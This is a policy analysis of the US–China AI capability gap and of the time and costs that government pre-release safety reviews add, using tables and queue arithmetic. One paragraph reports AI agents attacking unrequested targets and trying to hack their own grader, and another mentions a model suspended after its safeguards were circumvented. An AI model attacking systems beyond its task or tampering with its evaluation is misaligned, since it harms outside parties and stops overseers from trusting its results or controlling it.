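Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones range from almost nothing to nine months. Some of the best come from CAISI (2026), the US government's testing body, which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and from Epoch AI, which has compared the two countries' models since 2023. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) applies two indexes to Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot announced in July. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* includes DeepSeek's estimate of its own position. The most recent figure, from 27 November, is in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

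| Source | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up?* | Kimi K3, on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| DeepSeek, in Council on Foreign Relations | DeepSeek V4 | 3–6 |
| *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up?* | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4–5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Average since 2023 | 7 (range 4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 |
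| Ahmed | Chinese models in late 2026 | Up to 9 |

Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded instead that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model leading by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). But a small difference in score can take many months to close, so the percentage doesn't measure the lead in time.

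Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI chose in advance, some of them not public, the model performed like GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. It solved 32% of the tasks on CAISI's test of hacking skill, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71%. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the score in the Artificial Analysis index, which gives the shortest gap for Kimi K3.

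The June order covers hacking ability, so the gap in hacking skill matters most for that review. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models. But by October, Anthropic thought another Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

Release dates can also make the gap between American and Chinese models look smaller than it is. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos on 24 February, but the Kimi K3 comparison uses 7 April, when the model launched to partners. If every American developer held its models for 30 days longer, the published gap would shrink by about 30 days without any progress in China. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* adds that American companies test for safety much more thoroughly, which could hide another month of their lead.

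The next table compares each hold with leads of seven months (213 days) and 4.4 months (134 days). It assumes a 90-day cycle, no useful work during a wait, and no change in the pace of Chinese development.

| Hold | Development days lost in the first year | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 4.4-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day check before release | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| One six-week pause | 42 | 20% | 31% |
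| 14-day wait in every cycle | 49 | 23% | 37% |
| 60-day wait in every cycle | 146 | 69% | 109% |

In the worst case, a 60-day wait could use up the shorter lead within a year. If each new model makes research a third faster, the 60-day wait sets the developer back 52 days in the first year, or 24% of a seven-month lead, and the 14-day wait sets it back 14 days. Critics who worry about China have a much stronger argument against long waits in every cycle than against a check before release.

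The assumption about Chinese development is probably too pessimistic. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that what matters is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, data and researchers. The rest draws on the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output). *America First* similarly argues that slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too.

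Nobody knows how much of Chinese progress depends on American models. If a third of it did, and that third slowed in step with them, the 14-day wait would cut the American lead by 33 days in the first year instead of 49. Better protection against distillation would slow Chinese developers without slowing American ones, so it could offset some of the time spent on safety.

### Costs outside the calculation

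The June order gives the government at most 30 days of access before partner release, but TechTarget points out that the order doesn't specify what happens if the review finds a security problem. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 30 days and the tenth takes 120 because a problem has to be fixed. The average is 39 days, but a company that wants to be 95% sure of its launch date has to allow 120 days.

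**Queues.** By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to Forbes, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. If five developers each submitted a model every month, CAISI would receive 60 a year. By the queue formula, it would need capacity to test six models a month to keep the average review to one month. With capacity for 5.5, the average would be two months, so a review that Congress meant to take 30 days could take 60.

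If preparing for a review takes three full-time staff, that is 10% of the workforce at a company with 30 employees and 0.1% at one with 3,000. Few companies that small train frontier models, so the June order will affect most small companies as customers. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a known flaw that the next model is due to fix. A 30-day hold on the new model leaves customers with the flaw for another month, and smaller companies may have to move engineers onto a workaround.

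A safety review may deter developers from starting some projects. If the threshold for a covered model were public, researchers could look for models that developers had kept just below it. The threshold is classified, so this test is nearly impossible for outsiders. A developer that hasn't seen the framework also has more trouble staying below the threshold, but it might give up on a project that it fears would qualify.

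A review can also save time if it catches a problem that would have forced a developer to stop later. Two cases from this summer show how hard the time saved is to measure.

Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days in June. A longer check before launch might have found the way around its safeguards. But if the check added nine days to every launch, it would have to cut the chance of such a suspension by 47 percentage points (9/19) to save time on average, which is a lot to expect of any test. A smaller reduction would still justify the check, because a sudden suspension hurts customers more than a late launch.

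The other case is the Hugging Face breach, which led OpenAI to pause training. According to Amodei's September essay, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The models were unreleased and still being tested, so a check before public release would have come too late. A review before internal use might have helped, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much time it would have saved without knowing how long the pause lasted.

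Counting days therefore gives only modest support for review, and most of the case for it has to rest on the harm it might prevent. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the damage were $200 billion and a review cost the developer $2 billion in lost time, the review would be worth having if it cut the chance of that disaster by at least one percentage point. Both figures are guesses, and the first comes from someone campaigning for slower development. But most of the damage would fall on people outside the company, so a developer that considered only its own costs would choose too little review.

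### Lessons from older reviews

The most useful lesson from ethics boards is to find out what else the project is waiting for. Faster ethics approval saved little time at hospitals that were still negotiating contracts, and a faster government test will save little at a company that is still building its safeguards. Staffing matters as much for a testing agency as it did for the Forest Service or the export licensing office. Export license applications can also sit for months because officials haven't decided on a policy. AI developers could face the same delay, since the suspension of Fable 5 and the request to hold GPT-5.6 both came before the June framework was ready.

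Agencies that wrote one broad environmental study for a region could then review each project there in about half the usual time. An AI testing agency could likewise save time by examining a developer's security, monitoring and safeguards once, then checking only what had changed with each new model. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could make this easier, because they would already know the company's systems.

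The typical lengths of older reviews can't be applied directly to AI, because AI developers work on much shorter cycles. A 47-day ethics review is under 5% of the 33.5 months that the ISIS-2 heart trial spent recruiting, but the same wait in a 90-day AI cycle would make development up to 34% slower. The median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years. OpenAI would release about 15 versions in that time at its recent pace of one every 52 days.

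The older reviews also usually happen once per project, and delaying one hospital trial or wind farm rarely delays the next. Developers use AI models to build later models, so delays can accumulate. The closest parallel is SpaceX's Starship, where engineers use each test flight to improve the next rocket.

Slow reviews also tend to go out of date when the product keeps changing. A dam changes little during its review, but a developer may retrain a model several times during a 90-day check, and the government could approve a version that nobody plans to release. A short check with a right to test later versions would suit AI better than a long one, if the agency has enough staff to do the later tests.
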